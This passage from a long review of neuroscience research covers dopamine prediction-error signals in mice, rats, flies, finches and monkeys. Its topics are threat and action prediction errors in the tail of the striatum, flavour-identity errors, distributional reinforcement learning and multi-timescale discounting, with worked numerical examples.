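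The effect appeared on the first trial, before the mice had a chance to learn, so tail dopamine seems to influence immediate behavior as well as serve as a teaching signal. This differs from the 2018 finding that mice without tail dopamine reacted normally to air puffs at first. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that the results differ because an air puff strikes the eye directly, whereas a mouse has to judge whether a charging monster is dangerous.

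In a separate experiment, mice with their heads held still received a combination of light and sound. Stimulating dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum during the light and sound immediately made D1 neurons respond more strongly. By the next day, the D1 response to the light and sound alone had shrunk in control mice but not in mice whose axons had been stimulated. D2 neurons showed no significant change.

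In the monster task, D1 neurons in the tail promoted avoidance, and D2 neurons helped the mice overcome it. Destroying D1 neurons reduced avoidance on all three days, with six mice in each group. Destroying D2 neurons made no significant difference on the first day (p = 0.62), with 12 mice in each group. But the controls improved and the mice without D2 neurons did not, so by the third day the mice without D2 neurons avoided the monster more than the controls did (p = 0.006). The tail's D1 and D2 neurons seem to form the same pair of opposed pathways as in the rest of the striatum, but to control avoidance.

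The D2 neurons may also explain how fear can fade without a dip in dopamine. Drugs that activate either D1 or D2 receptors restored avoidance in mice without tail dopamine. A high dose of the D2 drug also stopped the mice from improving over later sessions. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that a mouse can overcome a threat only when little dopamine is acting on its D2 receptors. If so, the dopamine response to the threat would only have to shrink, not turn negative.

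Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* (2026) describes a test of the effect of this decline. Researchers taught mice that one odour predicted water, another an air puff and a third nothing. At first the mice blinked in anticipation of the air puff. Over repeated trials they blinked less and began to lick earlier for the water, while the dopamine response to the air puff declined. When the researchers used optogenetics to prevent the decline, the mice took longer to get used to the air puff and sought the water less effectively. The 2025 preprint *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum* reports the same sequence of blinking and licking in a very similar task. It may be an earlier version of the same study, so it should not count as a replication.

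### Ventral dopamine and the way back to the shelter

Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local*, recorded dopamine in both regions at once in mice that foraged for water near a monster. Ventral dopamine followed how fast a mouse was closing in on its current goal, which was the water on the way out and the shelter on the way back. Tail dopamine followed how near the monster was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it. They found that the two regions divide less cleanly into reward and threat than earlier work on the tail might suggest.

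TD learning predicts the ventral signal if value rises towards the goal. If each step nearer adds 1 to the value and γ is 1, a mouse that covers one step in a given moment produces an error of 1, and a mouse that covers two steps produces an error of 2. When the mouse turns back towards its shelter, the shelter becomes the place of highest value, and running towards it also produces positive errors.

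Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum made mice worse at pursuing distant water and also worse at avoiding the monster, much as losing tail dopamine does. A mouse can apparently avoid danger by heading for a place it values or by reacting to the threat in front of it, and it needs both to avoid the monster normally. Green and colleagues therefore distinguish the two systems by the information they use. Ventral dopamine supports navigation to goals at fixed places in the arena, and tail dopamine supports responses to a threat's position relative to the mouse's body.

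An avoidance deficit alone therefore does not show that a region carries a threat signal. The case that the tail carries one depends on the recordings, the effects of stimulation, and the contrast between air puffs and bitter water.

The 2013 review *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes animals that, after losing midbrain dopamine neurons, failed to learn to avoid a shock but could still escape once it had begun. Damage limited to dopamine axons in the ventral striatum also impaired avoidance. One explanation is that successful avoidance is itself rewarding. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025) reports that dopamine in the VTA and nucleus accumbens rises when avoidance turns out better than expected, as it does for an unexpectedly good reward.

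Other dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens are harder to describe as reward. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* (2022) reports that unpleasant events and the cues that predict them excite dopamine axons in the ventral part of the accumbens. Rewards excite the same axons, so the signal may reflect how important an event is rather than how dangerous. Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Learns From Fear, Thanks to Dopamine* describes a 2025 study of animals learning to avoid harm. Dopamine in the ventromedial shell of the accumbens responded early in learning, while dopamine in the core supported longer-term threat prediction. Dopamine therefore responds to danger in parts of the striatum other than the tail, and a region's role can depend on how far learning has gone.

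### Separate compartments in fruit flies

Fruit flies show that a brain can use separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment. A fly learns about odours in a structure called the mushroom body, which is divided into compartments. As Watabe-Uchida and Uchida describe, some compartments receive dopamine signals about reward and others about punishment. Water, sweetness and nutrients also have separate compartments.

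The axons that carry information about odours run through several compartments, and dopamine can change their connections in each one more or less independently. Output neurons in each compartment promote approach or avoidance. If an odour comes with punishment, dopamine changes that odour's connections in a punishment compartment and can leave its connections in the reward compartments unchanged. The fly can therefore store separate good and bad predictions about the same odour.

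The mouse striatum has a similar layout in some respects. Most axons from the auditory and visual cortex end in the tail, but some continue into more forward regions, where the dopamine signals are different. The tail could therefore learn that a sound predicts a threat while other regions learn the sound's value. The comparison is useful even if flies and mammals did not inherit this arrangement from a common ancestor, because it shows that the arrangement works. But a compartment in the fly brain could learn from a signal that only registers punishment, so the fly's anatomy is not evidence that each compartment computes its own prediction error.

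### Is threat only negative reward?

A defender of the one-reward claim can reply that an air puff is just a negative reward. Suppose the water is worth 5 to a mouse and the monster is worth −3. On a single scale, the trip is worth 2, the same as a trip with no monster for water worth 2. If dopamine follows this total, the monster and a disappointingly small drop of water should both lower dopamine, and a mouse that lost the signal should have trouble learning from both.

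Ventral dopamine mostly fits this description. It falls for air puffs, bitter tastes and missing rewards, and mice without it are worse at both pursuing water and avoiding the monster. Tail dopamine cannot be following the total, because it rises for the monster and hardly responds to water. It does not signal negative reward either. If it did, it should also rise for bitter water and missing rewards, and mice without it should have trouble learning to avoid bitter water and small drops, but they learn to avoid both.

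A single scale would also lose information. If a port gives water with a value of 5 and an air puff with a value of −5, its total is 0, the same as for an empty port. A mouse that had learned only the total would not know to stay away once it was no longer thirsty. If it had learned separate predictions of 5 for water and 5 for threat, halving the weight on water would be enough to keep it away. The mice that still hurried back from the monster after learning to reach the water seem to have kept a separate threat prediction. But a single scale could also explain this behaviour if the shelter had gained value while the monster was there.

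It is less certain that the tail signal is about threat. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues mapped dopamine across the striatum in 66 mice and found that it rose with the loudness of a plain tone only in the tail. Schultz had argued that many dopamine responses to unpleasant events reflect their physical impact, and this result could be an example. Akiti would reply that intensity is the brain's first guess about danger, which experience then corrects. In the 2017 study, the response to a new odour faded more slowly when either an air puff or water followed than when nothing did. The result with water fits a prediction about noticeable events in general better than a prediction about threat.

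On either reading, mice learn from a signal that is not an error about the amount of reward. The tail is therefore the strongest evidence so far against both the one-reward claim and the broadcast claim. The signal doesn't dip when an expected threat doesn't appear, so it is at best an incomplete prediction error, and researchers have since found prediction errors about actions in the same region. The common-currency claim is unaffected, because a thirsty mouse could still weigh the water against the monster on one scale.

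## Prediction errors about identity and action, 2017 to 2025

Mice dislike air puffs, so a defender of the one-reward claim can at least try to treat an air puff as negative reward. Other dopamine responses are harder to explain in terms of reward. Some dopamine neurons respond when a drink changes flavour but not value, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises when a mouse makes a turn that is not yet habitual.

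### Same worth, different flavour

Much of the work on flavour comes from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. In *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features*, Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017) found that neurons that signal ordinary reward prediction errors also responded when an expected reward changed without changing in value. TD learning predicts no response, because the reward is worth what the animal expected.

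Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, asked whether dopamine neurons also signal what has changed. An odour indicated which of two wells would give rats a drink of one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. During each session, the researchers left out expected drops, added unexpected ones, and changed the flavour of all three drops or only one. The rats moved faster for three drops than for one, but equally fast for both flavours. They also showed no preference when given a bottle of each flavour.

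The 30 neurons that the researchers classified as dopaminergic fired more for extra drops and less for missing ones. They also fired more when the flavour changed in either direction. Neurons that responded strongly to one change tended to respond strongly to the other, so the flavour that had arrived could not be identified from any single neuron's firing.

A program trained on some trials could identify the flavour on others from the pattern of activity across all 30 neurons, but only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only early in a block of trials. By the last ten trials, its accuracy had fallen to chance. If the neurons had simply been responding to taste, they would have kept distinguishing the flavours.

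The same paper reports a similar result in 23 people, who learned which pictures predicted a sweet or a savoury food smell. When the researchers swapped the smells without warning, a program could identify the unexpected smell from midbrain fMRI activity about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On later trials it did no better than chance.

### Could the flavour response still be about reward?

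One explanation is Schultz's detection response, a burst to anything that might turn out to be a reward. The average response to a change of flavour looks much like this burst.

The decoding result is harder to explain by novelty alone, because the program could not tell the two changes apart if the signal were the same for both. Small differences in preference might explain it. Suppose one rat values grape at 1.1 and punch at 1, and another values grape at 1 and punch at 1.1, so that on average they have no preference. When grape unexpectedly replaces punch, the first rat's error is 0.1 and the second's is −0.1. When punch replaces grape, the signs reverse. A program that combined the activity of neurons from both rats could identify the flavour from these ordinary reward prediction errors, and would fail once the rats expected the new drink.

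The recordings did combine neurons from several rats, but Stalnaker and colleagues found no difference in speed between the flavours in individual rats either, which is evidence against this explanation. A rat's preference might be too small to affect its speed, but it would still have to produce a difference in firing that the program could detect. Another possible explanation is that the brain makes separate predictions for grape and punch, each with its own reward error.

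In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) again found dopamine responses to both extra drops and changed flavours in normal rats. These responses depended differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, two areas that represent the specific features of rewards. The flavour response therefore seems to draw on detailed knowledge of the expected drink, but every experiment of this kind involves a reward.

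### Learning that one neutral cue follows another

In sensory preconditioning, an animal first experiences two neutral cues in succession, such as a tone and then a click, without any reward. The experimenter later pairs the click with food. If the animal then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have connected the tone with the click. The reward prediction error should be zero while the animal makes this connection. Gershman (2017) lists the responses of dopamine neurons in this procedure among the puzzles for the standard theory.

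In 2017, Schoenbaum's laboratory combined sensory preconditioning with blocking. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. The next day, A appeared together with a new cue, either C or D, and X followed as before. Since A already predicted X, the rats had little to learn about C or D. In 18 rats, however, a laser activated VTA dopamine neurons for two seconds at the start of X on trials with C. On trials with D, the laser came on two to three minutes after X ended.

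The researchers then paired X with sugar pellets for four days and finally presented C and D alone. The stimulated rats searched the food cup more during C than during D, while 19 control rats treated the two cues alike. Stimulation had restored the blocked learning, although the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.049).

As in Steinberg's experiment, the laser might have given C a value of its own. To test this, the researchers made five of the stimulated rats ill just after they ate the pellets, so that the rats no longer wanted them. Five others became ill at a different time. The rats that had lost interest in the pellets searched less during C than the others did. A value stored with C should not have changed, because C was absent when the rats fell ill. The rats seem to have used C to predict X, and X to predict the pellets.

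C might also have gained value later, if X reminded the rats of C while they were eating the pellets. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this possibility by offering rats a cue as their only reward. The rats worked for a cue that had come directly before food, and for one that had gained value through second-order conditioning, but not for a preconditioned cue.

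*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes a test of whether dopamine bursts add value to a cue or strengthen the connection between cues. When rats experience two neutral cues together several times, they later respond more to the first cue, but after many pairings they respond less. Stimulating dopamine neurons during the pairings should increase the response if the bursts add value, but bring on the decline sooner if they strengthen the connection. The result supported the second prediction.

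Dopamine also seems necessary for this learning. In another 2017 experiment, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons in 17 rats for 2.5 seconds around the change from one neutral cue to the next. These rats later searched for food less during the first cue of that pair than during the first cue of a pair they had learned normally. The 24 control rats showed no such difference. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) reached a similar conclusion in a different laboratory, using a mild shock instead of food. Rats given a drug that blocks D1 or D2 receptors before the neutral pairings learned less from them.

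None of these manipulations shows what dopamine normally does when one neutral cue follows another. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum during sensory preconditioning. In both regions, release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. In the final test, dopamine in the accumbens also reflected the value the rats could infer for a cue that had never come before food.

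In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) conclude from such experiments in rats and humans that dopamine carries much more than an error in overall value. Together, the natural signals, the stimulation and the suppression are strong evidence against the one-reward claim. But Dudhabhate and Costa note that other researchers explain some of dopamine's departures from the standard theory by salience or by learning about causes, so the form of the error is still disputed.

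The case against the broadcast claim is weaker. The laser activated a more or less random set of VTA neurons, yet the rats learned something specific. A single number meaning "something unexpected happened" could have this effect if each target area learned about whatever cues were active there at the time. Alternatively, Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the extra activity might help restore the dopamine neurons' normal pattern, since information about the cue still reaches them during stimulation. Nobody has shown that target areas use this pattern to learn.

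### An error about the action taken

An animal can also predict its own actions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) tested whether dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals errors in these predictions. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. One side port gave water if most of the tones were low, and the other gave water if most were high.

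An action prediction error is the difference between the action the mouse takes and the action that is habitual for that sound. For the action taken, the model computes

action prediction error = 1 − A(sound, action)

and then strengthens the association:

A(sound, action) changes by ε × action prediction error.

A measures how strongly the sound predicts the action, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and ε (epsilon) is the learning rate. Reward does not appear in either equation, so the error is large for an unusual turn and small for a habitual one, whether or not the turn earns water.

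Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when mice turned away from the side of the brain where the researchers were recording. It barely responded to water, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly. As the mice learned the task, the response in the tail shrank, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not explain the decline. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same turn to the same sound on the previous trial.

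These changes could reflect growing familiarity with the task as a whole. To test the link between sound and action, the researchers replaced one familiar sound with white noise but still required the same turn. The response in the tail during the turn grew, as expected if the new sound did not yet predict the turn. Giving three times as much water as usual, or none, made no significant difference.

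The evidence has limits. The sound, the turn and the outcome together explained only about 5.5% of the variation in the tail signal in the typical mouse, against 31.3% in the ventral striatum. The researchers also left out eight mice whose signals responded to reward. That could have biased the results, but when they examined six of those brains, the optical fibre had missed the tail in every one.

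To find out whether mice learn from the signal, the researchers stimulated dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain when a sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly favoured that turn. The stimulation did not affect the choice on the same trial, so it was not just pushing the mice to one side. In an open arena, it did not start movements or make the mice seek out or avoid a place.

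Natural dopamine was similarly related to later choices. After a larger response in the tail, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path to the port was more similar to the last one. The first result came from only four mice and the second from six.

Mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum learned the task more slowly and reached lower accuracy. They moved between the ports as quickly as other mice, so a movement problem did not explain the deficit. According to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), mice with damage to the tail itself did as well as the controls until they were choosing correctly on about 60 to 70% of trials, after which the controls did better.

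### How repetition outlasts reward

This timing makes sense because a system that only strengthens repeated actions cannot learn which action earns water. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, such a system kept turning left and right at random. When they added a system that learned from reward prediction errors, the reward system began to favour the correct turns, and the action system then strengthened them. Together, the two systems learned faster than the reward system did alone.

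A habit can keep growing after the mouse has nothing left to learn about reward, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a turn earns water worth 1, and the mouse already predicts this exactly. The sound predicts the turn with a strength of only 0.2. Both learning rates are 0.5. The water stops after the fourth trial, but the mouse keeps making the same turn.

| Trial | Reward prediction error | Value afterwards | Action prediction error | Strength of the habit afterwards |
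|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 5 (no water) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| 6 (no water) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.988 |

On the first four trials, the reward prediction error is zero, but the habit grows from 0.2 to 0.95. When the water stops, the value of the turn falls quickly, while each repetition makes the habit slightly stronger. The mouse changes its behaviour only if the reward system can outweigh the habit.

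Greenstreet and colleagues saw no dips in dopamine in the tail of the striatum during turns, so they left negative errors out of their model. In the model, choosing right therefore strengthens the habit of choosing right without weakening the habit of choosing left. This would help explain why a new habit can replace an old one without removing it.

For habits to take over, the reward system's influence on action also has to fade. In the simulations, this happens as reward becomes predictable, although the system retains its memory of the reward. Mice showed a similar change. Switching off output neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it disrupted the choices of mice that had learned the task well.

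An animal with a habit typically repeats an action even when it no longer wants the outcome, as the model predicts. But the sound experiment did not show that action prediction errors are necessary for habits, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reported in 2025 that the team was still testing whether they are.

Researchers also don't know how far the idea applies beyond the tail of the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum might carry action prediction errors. But *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habits, mostly followed outcomes, dipped after bad ones, and most closely resembled errors about the value of an action.

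### Threat or habit in the tail of the striatum?

The Harvard group had attributed dopamine in the tail to threat after measuring whether mice avoided unpleasant or unfamiliar things. In the sound task, mice in a familiar box chose between two safe ports, and the researchers analyzed each turn separately. One group could therefore have missed a signal that the other group's task elicited.

Some results conflict even when the tasks are similar. Tail dopamine rose for a quiet tone in the Harvard recordings, but Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response when they played louder sounds, of 60 to 80 decibels, to mice exploring the box. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since these mice had heard the tones many times, but their tail dopamine did not respond to unfamiliar white noise either. Greenstreet and colleagues also played quiet background noise throughout the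 task and muffled the clicks of the water valves.

The stimulation results are harder to reconcile. Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum at a water port made the Harvard mice avoid that port, but Greenstreet and colleagues found no effect when they stimulated it as mice reached a side port. Their stimulation changed later choices only when they delivered it at the central port, as the mouse was about to turn. The two groups may have activated different axons, or activated them to different degrees.

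Each account can explain some of the other's results. Fleeing from a new object is an unusual action and should produce smaller action prediction errors as it becomes habitual. But the air-puff experiments involved danger without a choice between left and right. The response to turns might shrink because the mouse comes to feel safe, but this would not explain why the response depended on the direction of the turn.

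Greenstreet and colleagues found that both signals can occur in the tail of the striatum. When they showed some of their mice an expanding dark shape overhead, like an approaching predator, dopamine in the tail responded. They suggest that separate dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. Other laboratories have found that dopamine neurons marked by the gene *Vglut2* respond to threats and that those marked by *Anxa1* respond when the animal speeds up. Both types send axons to the tail.

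Another recording of total dopamine would mix the two signals, so a better experiment would record the two types separately while varying danger and habit independently. For example, mice could practice one turn until it became habitual. On some trials, an unexpected air puff would follow the turn, and on others a new sound would cue the same turn, with no air puff. If the types carry different errors, the *Vglut2* axons should respond more to the air puff and the *Anxa1* axons more to the turn after the new sound.

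The researchers would then have to silence each type during learning. If the tail has two teaching signals, silencing the *Vglut2* neurons should impair avoidance but not the late stage of the sound task, and silencing the *Anxa1* neurons should impair the late stage of the sound task but not avoidance. If silencing either type impaired both kinds of learning, the two types would probably contribute to a common signal.

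### Dopamine and birdsong

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until his own resembles it. He receives no food for a good copy. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this as reinforcement learning in which the bird has to judge his own performance, so the reward comes from inside his brain.

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons carry errors in this judgement. While adult finches sang, they played a distorting sound over a chosen syllable in some renditions. Dopamine neurons that supply Area X, the song region of the striatum, fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, they fired more at the moment the distortion could have come. This increase suggests that the signal is a prediction error, because the bird heard only his normal song.

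Two laboratories extended this work to natural learning in 2025. Gadagkar's group followed young finches as they practised. Dopamine in Area X rose after a syllable that was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than his recent attempts had been, and fell after one that was further from it. Richard Mooney's laboratory also found that dopamine followed the quality of each rendition, and that young birds needed dopamine signalling to learn their song.

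Evidence from another species suggests that birds use dopamine to correct mistakes. Bengalese finches normally adjust their song when researchers alter the pitch the birds hear. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports that loss of dopamine disrupted this adjustment. According to the paper, dopamine may affect effort as well as carry error signals, since its loss also changed the sound of the song.

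These results are compatible with the one-reward claim if a good match counts as a reward. In a formal model, r can stand for the quality of a syllable or for a drop of juice. But if every goal counts as a reward, the claim has little content unless song, food and water also contribute to the same total. The action prediction error does not fit even this broader definition of reward, because an unusual turn produces the same error whether it brings the mouse closer to its goal or further away.

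## Many forecasts of the same reward, 2020 to 2025

Dopamine neurons can also send different errors about a single drop of water. If one neuron's error is based on a prediction of 3 microlitres and another's on a prediction of 5, a drop of 4 produces a positive error in the first and a negative error in the second. Distributional reinforcement learning describes how a brain could learn several predictions of the same reward and what it could gain from them. Computer scientists developed the method to train programs, including ones that play video games. In 2020, a team from DeepMind, Harvard University and University College London used it to reinterpret the recordings from which Eshel and colleagues had concluded that dopamine neurons share one error.

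### Two learning rates for each predictor

A standard TD learner has one learning rate, and its prediction settles at the average reward. A distributional learner makes many predictions of the same reward at once, and each predictor has two learning rates. If no further reward follows, the rule for each prediction V is

error = reward − V

V changes by α⁺ × error if the error is positive, and by α⁻ × error if it is negative.

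The balance between the two rates is

τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻),

where τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. A predictor with a τ above 0.5 learns more from positive errors, so it settles on a prediction above the average. Researchers call such a predictor optimistic, and one with a τ below 0.5 pessimistic.

Suppose an odour predicts a drop of either 2 or 6 microlitres, with equal probability. A prediction stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance:

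α⁺ × (6 − V) = α⁻ × (V − 2)

Dividing both sides by α⁺ + α⁻ gives τ(6 − V) = (1 − τ)(V − 2), which simplifies to V = 2 + 4τ. The table shows three predictors after learning, and their errors if the experimenter then gives a drop of 4 microlitres.

| τ | Prediction | Error for a drop of 2 | Error for a drop of 4 | Error for a drop of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
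| 0.75 | 5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

Each predictor settles on a number that statisticians call an expectile of the rewards. The expectile for τ = 0.5 is the mean, and the others generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. If the predictors took a fixed step up or down after each error, regardless of the error's size, they would settle on quantiles instead. In this example, the quantiles would be 2 for every τ below 0.5 and 6 for every τ above it.

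Together, the predictions contain information that the average leaves out. If every drop were 4 microlitres, all three predictors would settle at 4, but if the drops were 2 or 6 and still averaged 4, the predictors would settle at different values. An animal that needed at least 5 microlitres could use this difference to choose the variable source.

### A second look at Eshel's recordings

Scaled copies of one error can differ in size but not in sign. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, therefore looked for differences in sign among the responses of Eshel's 40 neurons to the seven drop sizes. For each neuron they estimated a reversal point, the drop size at which its response changed from below baseline to above it. A drop of that size produces no error, so it equals the prediction used to compute the neuron's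 error. Under the standard theory, all the neurons should have the same reversal point, apart from noise.

The neurons reversed at different drop sizes, some between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. After a drop of 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below it. When the researchers split the trials at random into two halves, a neuron's reversal point in one half predicted its reversal point in the other, with a correlation of 0.58. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above baseline after the 5-microlitre drop and 5 fired below it, so differences between mice do not explain the result.

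These differences are compatible with the single scaled curve Eshel fitted, because responses near the reversal point are small and contribute little to the total variation. Dabney and colleagues also left out the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when the neurons fired more for drops of every size. This early burst resembles Schultz's detection response, and including it would make the neurons look more alike.

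If unequal learning rates produce the different predictions, optimistic neurons should also respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones. The researchers measured each neuron's slope above and below its reversal point and used the two slopes to estimate τ. The average was 0.48, close to an even balance, but many neurons differed significantly from it. As the model predicts, neurons with a higher τ had higher reversal points.

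Dabney and colleagues used 40 pairs of τ and reversal point to infer the distribution of rewards the mice had learned to expect. In the example above, they would look for a distribution whose expectiles are 3, 4 and 5. The distribution they recovered from the neurons had several of the real distribution's peaks, but the same procedure failed on a simulated standard learner.

They also reread Eshel's second experiment, which used odours with different probabilities of water. If water is worth 1, the expectiles are:

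| τ | 10% odour | 50% odour | 90% odour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

An optimistic neuron should respond to the 50% odour almost as it does to the 90% odour, and a pessimistic neuron should respond to it more as it does to the 10% odour. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, when chance would produce about 3 in total. The neighbouring GABA neurons, which supply part of the prediction for the subtraction, were similarly divided, with 12 of 36 optimistic and 11 pessimistic in one mouse. The dopamine neurons therefore seem to differ in the predictions they receive, as well as in how they turn errors into spikes.

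The researchers had recorded most of the neurons on different days, so the differences could have arisen because a mouse expected more water on some days than on others. But a neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed.

The link between slopes and reversal points is weaker evidence, since both measurements came from a neuron's responses to the same drops. Muller, Butler and colleagues measured them at different moments in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024). Two monkeys chose between pictures that predicted a fixed reward with different probabilities. The researchers analysed 41 neurons that behaved as if they carried reward prediction errors, all in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area involved in learning from outcomes. A neuron's slopes after the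 outcome predicted its reversal point when the pictures appeared (a correlation of 0.41). The reversal points were also consistent across two sets of pictures, so the neurons were not just responding to what a picture looked like.

In a second task, the value of each picture changed every five to nine trials, which let Muller and colleagues observe the learning itself. Some neurons' predictions rose quickly after a positive error and fell slowly after a negative one, while others rose slowly and fell quickly. Neurons with relatively steep responses to positive errors also tended to learn relatively fast from them, though the correlation was modest (0.37). The researchers found no consistent diversity in two other frontal areas, but those areas had few suitable neurons. The results show distributional learning in the cortex of monkeys, but they don't establish what the monkeys' dopamine neurons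 do.

### Equal averages and unequal spreads in the striatum

If the striatum stored only the average reward, differences between dopamine neurons would be of little use. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used six odours to test what the striatum stores in mice. Two odours predicted nothing, two predicted exactly 4 microlitres of water, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. A standard learner, which tracks only the average reward, would assign the same value to all four rewarded odours. The mice licked about as much for the variable odours as for the certain ones, so a difference in neural activity between the two would be hard to attribute to movement or preference.

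The 2024 preprint of the study reports recordings from 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. In the second before the reward, the neurons' activity differed most between odours that predicted water and odours that did not. It differed less between odours that predicted a fixed reward and odours that predicted a variable one. Two odours that predicted the same rewards produced more similar activity than two odours with the same average reward but a different spread. A program trained to tell one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour could also distinguish the other pair, so the neurons carried information about spread that did not depend on the particular odour.

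The pattern of firing across many neurons carried that information. Lowet and colleagues found fewer single neurons whose firing tracked the variance of the reward than they would expect if neurons merely preferred some odours to others. The pattern was clearest in the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens.

In five mice, the researchers had destroyed dopamine neurons supplying the lateral ventral striatum on one side of the brain before training. On the damaged side, activity for odours predicting certain rewards was less distinct from activity for those predicting variable rewards than it was on the healthy side, but activity for rewarded and unrewarded odours was just as distinct. Dopamine thus seems to help the striatum learn how much rewards vary. The damage also made activity for different odours somewhat harder to tell apart overall, although most of the extra confusion was between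 odours predicting certain and variable rewards.

It is less clear why information about the average survived. The toxin may have spared some dopamine neurons, or the information may have arrived from the healthy side through the cortex. Lowet and colleagues also raise the possibility that animals can learn average reward without dopamine, which would contradict the standard theory much more seriously than distributional learning does.

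In their model, D1 and D2 neurons represent different parts of the reward distribution. Connections onto D1 neurons change more after positive errors, so their predictions are optimistic. Connections onto D2 neurons change more after negative errors, so their predictions are pessimistic. D2 neurons also fire less as the predicted reward rises. With the expectiles from the earlier example, a D1 neuron with a τ of 0.75 predicts 0 for the empty odour, 4 for the certain one and 5 for the variable one. A D2 neuron with a τ of 0.25 predicts 0, 4 and 3. The variable odour should therefore be further from the empty odour than the certain one is in D1 activity, and closer in D2 activity.

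Lowet and colleagues found both patterns when they imaged 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons, using four mice for each class. In other mice, they switched the two classes on or off with light while the mice waited for water. The changes in licking fitted this model better than most other ways of coding a distribution, such as one in which each neuron represents the probability of a single reward size. A version with quantiles fitted about equally well, so the experiment does not show that the striatum uses expectiles rather than quantiles.

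### When the reward will arrive

A single value also combines how large a reward is with how soon it will come. If the discount factor γ is 0.5 per second, 4 microlitres in one second and 8 microlitres in two seconds both have a value of 2. A second predictor with a γ of 0.8 values the first reward at 3.2 and the second at 5.12. Dividing the second predictor's value by the first's gives 1.6 for the earlier reward and 2.56, or 1.6 squared, for the later one. This ratio depends only on the delay, so two predictors are enough to work out when a single reward will come and then how large it is.

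Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether dopamine neurons in the VTA discount future rewards at different rates. Eight mice learned four odours that predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded from 78 identified dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, such as a strong enough response to the odours. On average, the neurons responded less to odours that predicted a longer wait, as TD learning predicts. But some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually. The neurons' estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could also use the neurons' responses to an odour to decode roughly when the water would come.

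These neurons may help explain why people and animals tend to discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently, a pattern that psychologists call hyperbolic. TD learning with one discount factor is exponential, meaning that each second of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Averaging two exponential predictors can produce a pattern similar to the hyperbolic one. With discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8, the average value of a reward of 1 is 0.5 after one second, 0.34 after two and 0.26 after three, so the first second removes half of the value and the third removes less than a quarter of what is left. Masset and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted single neurons better than hyperbolic ones, but they found no correlation between a neuron's discounting and the discounting they inferred from the mice's licking.

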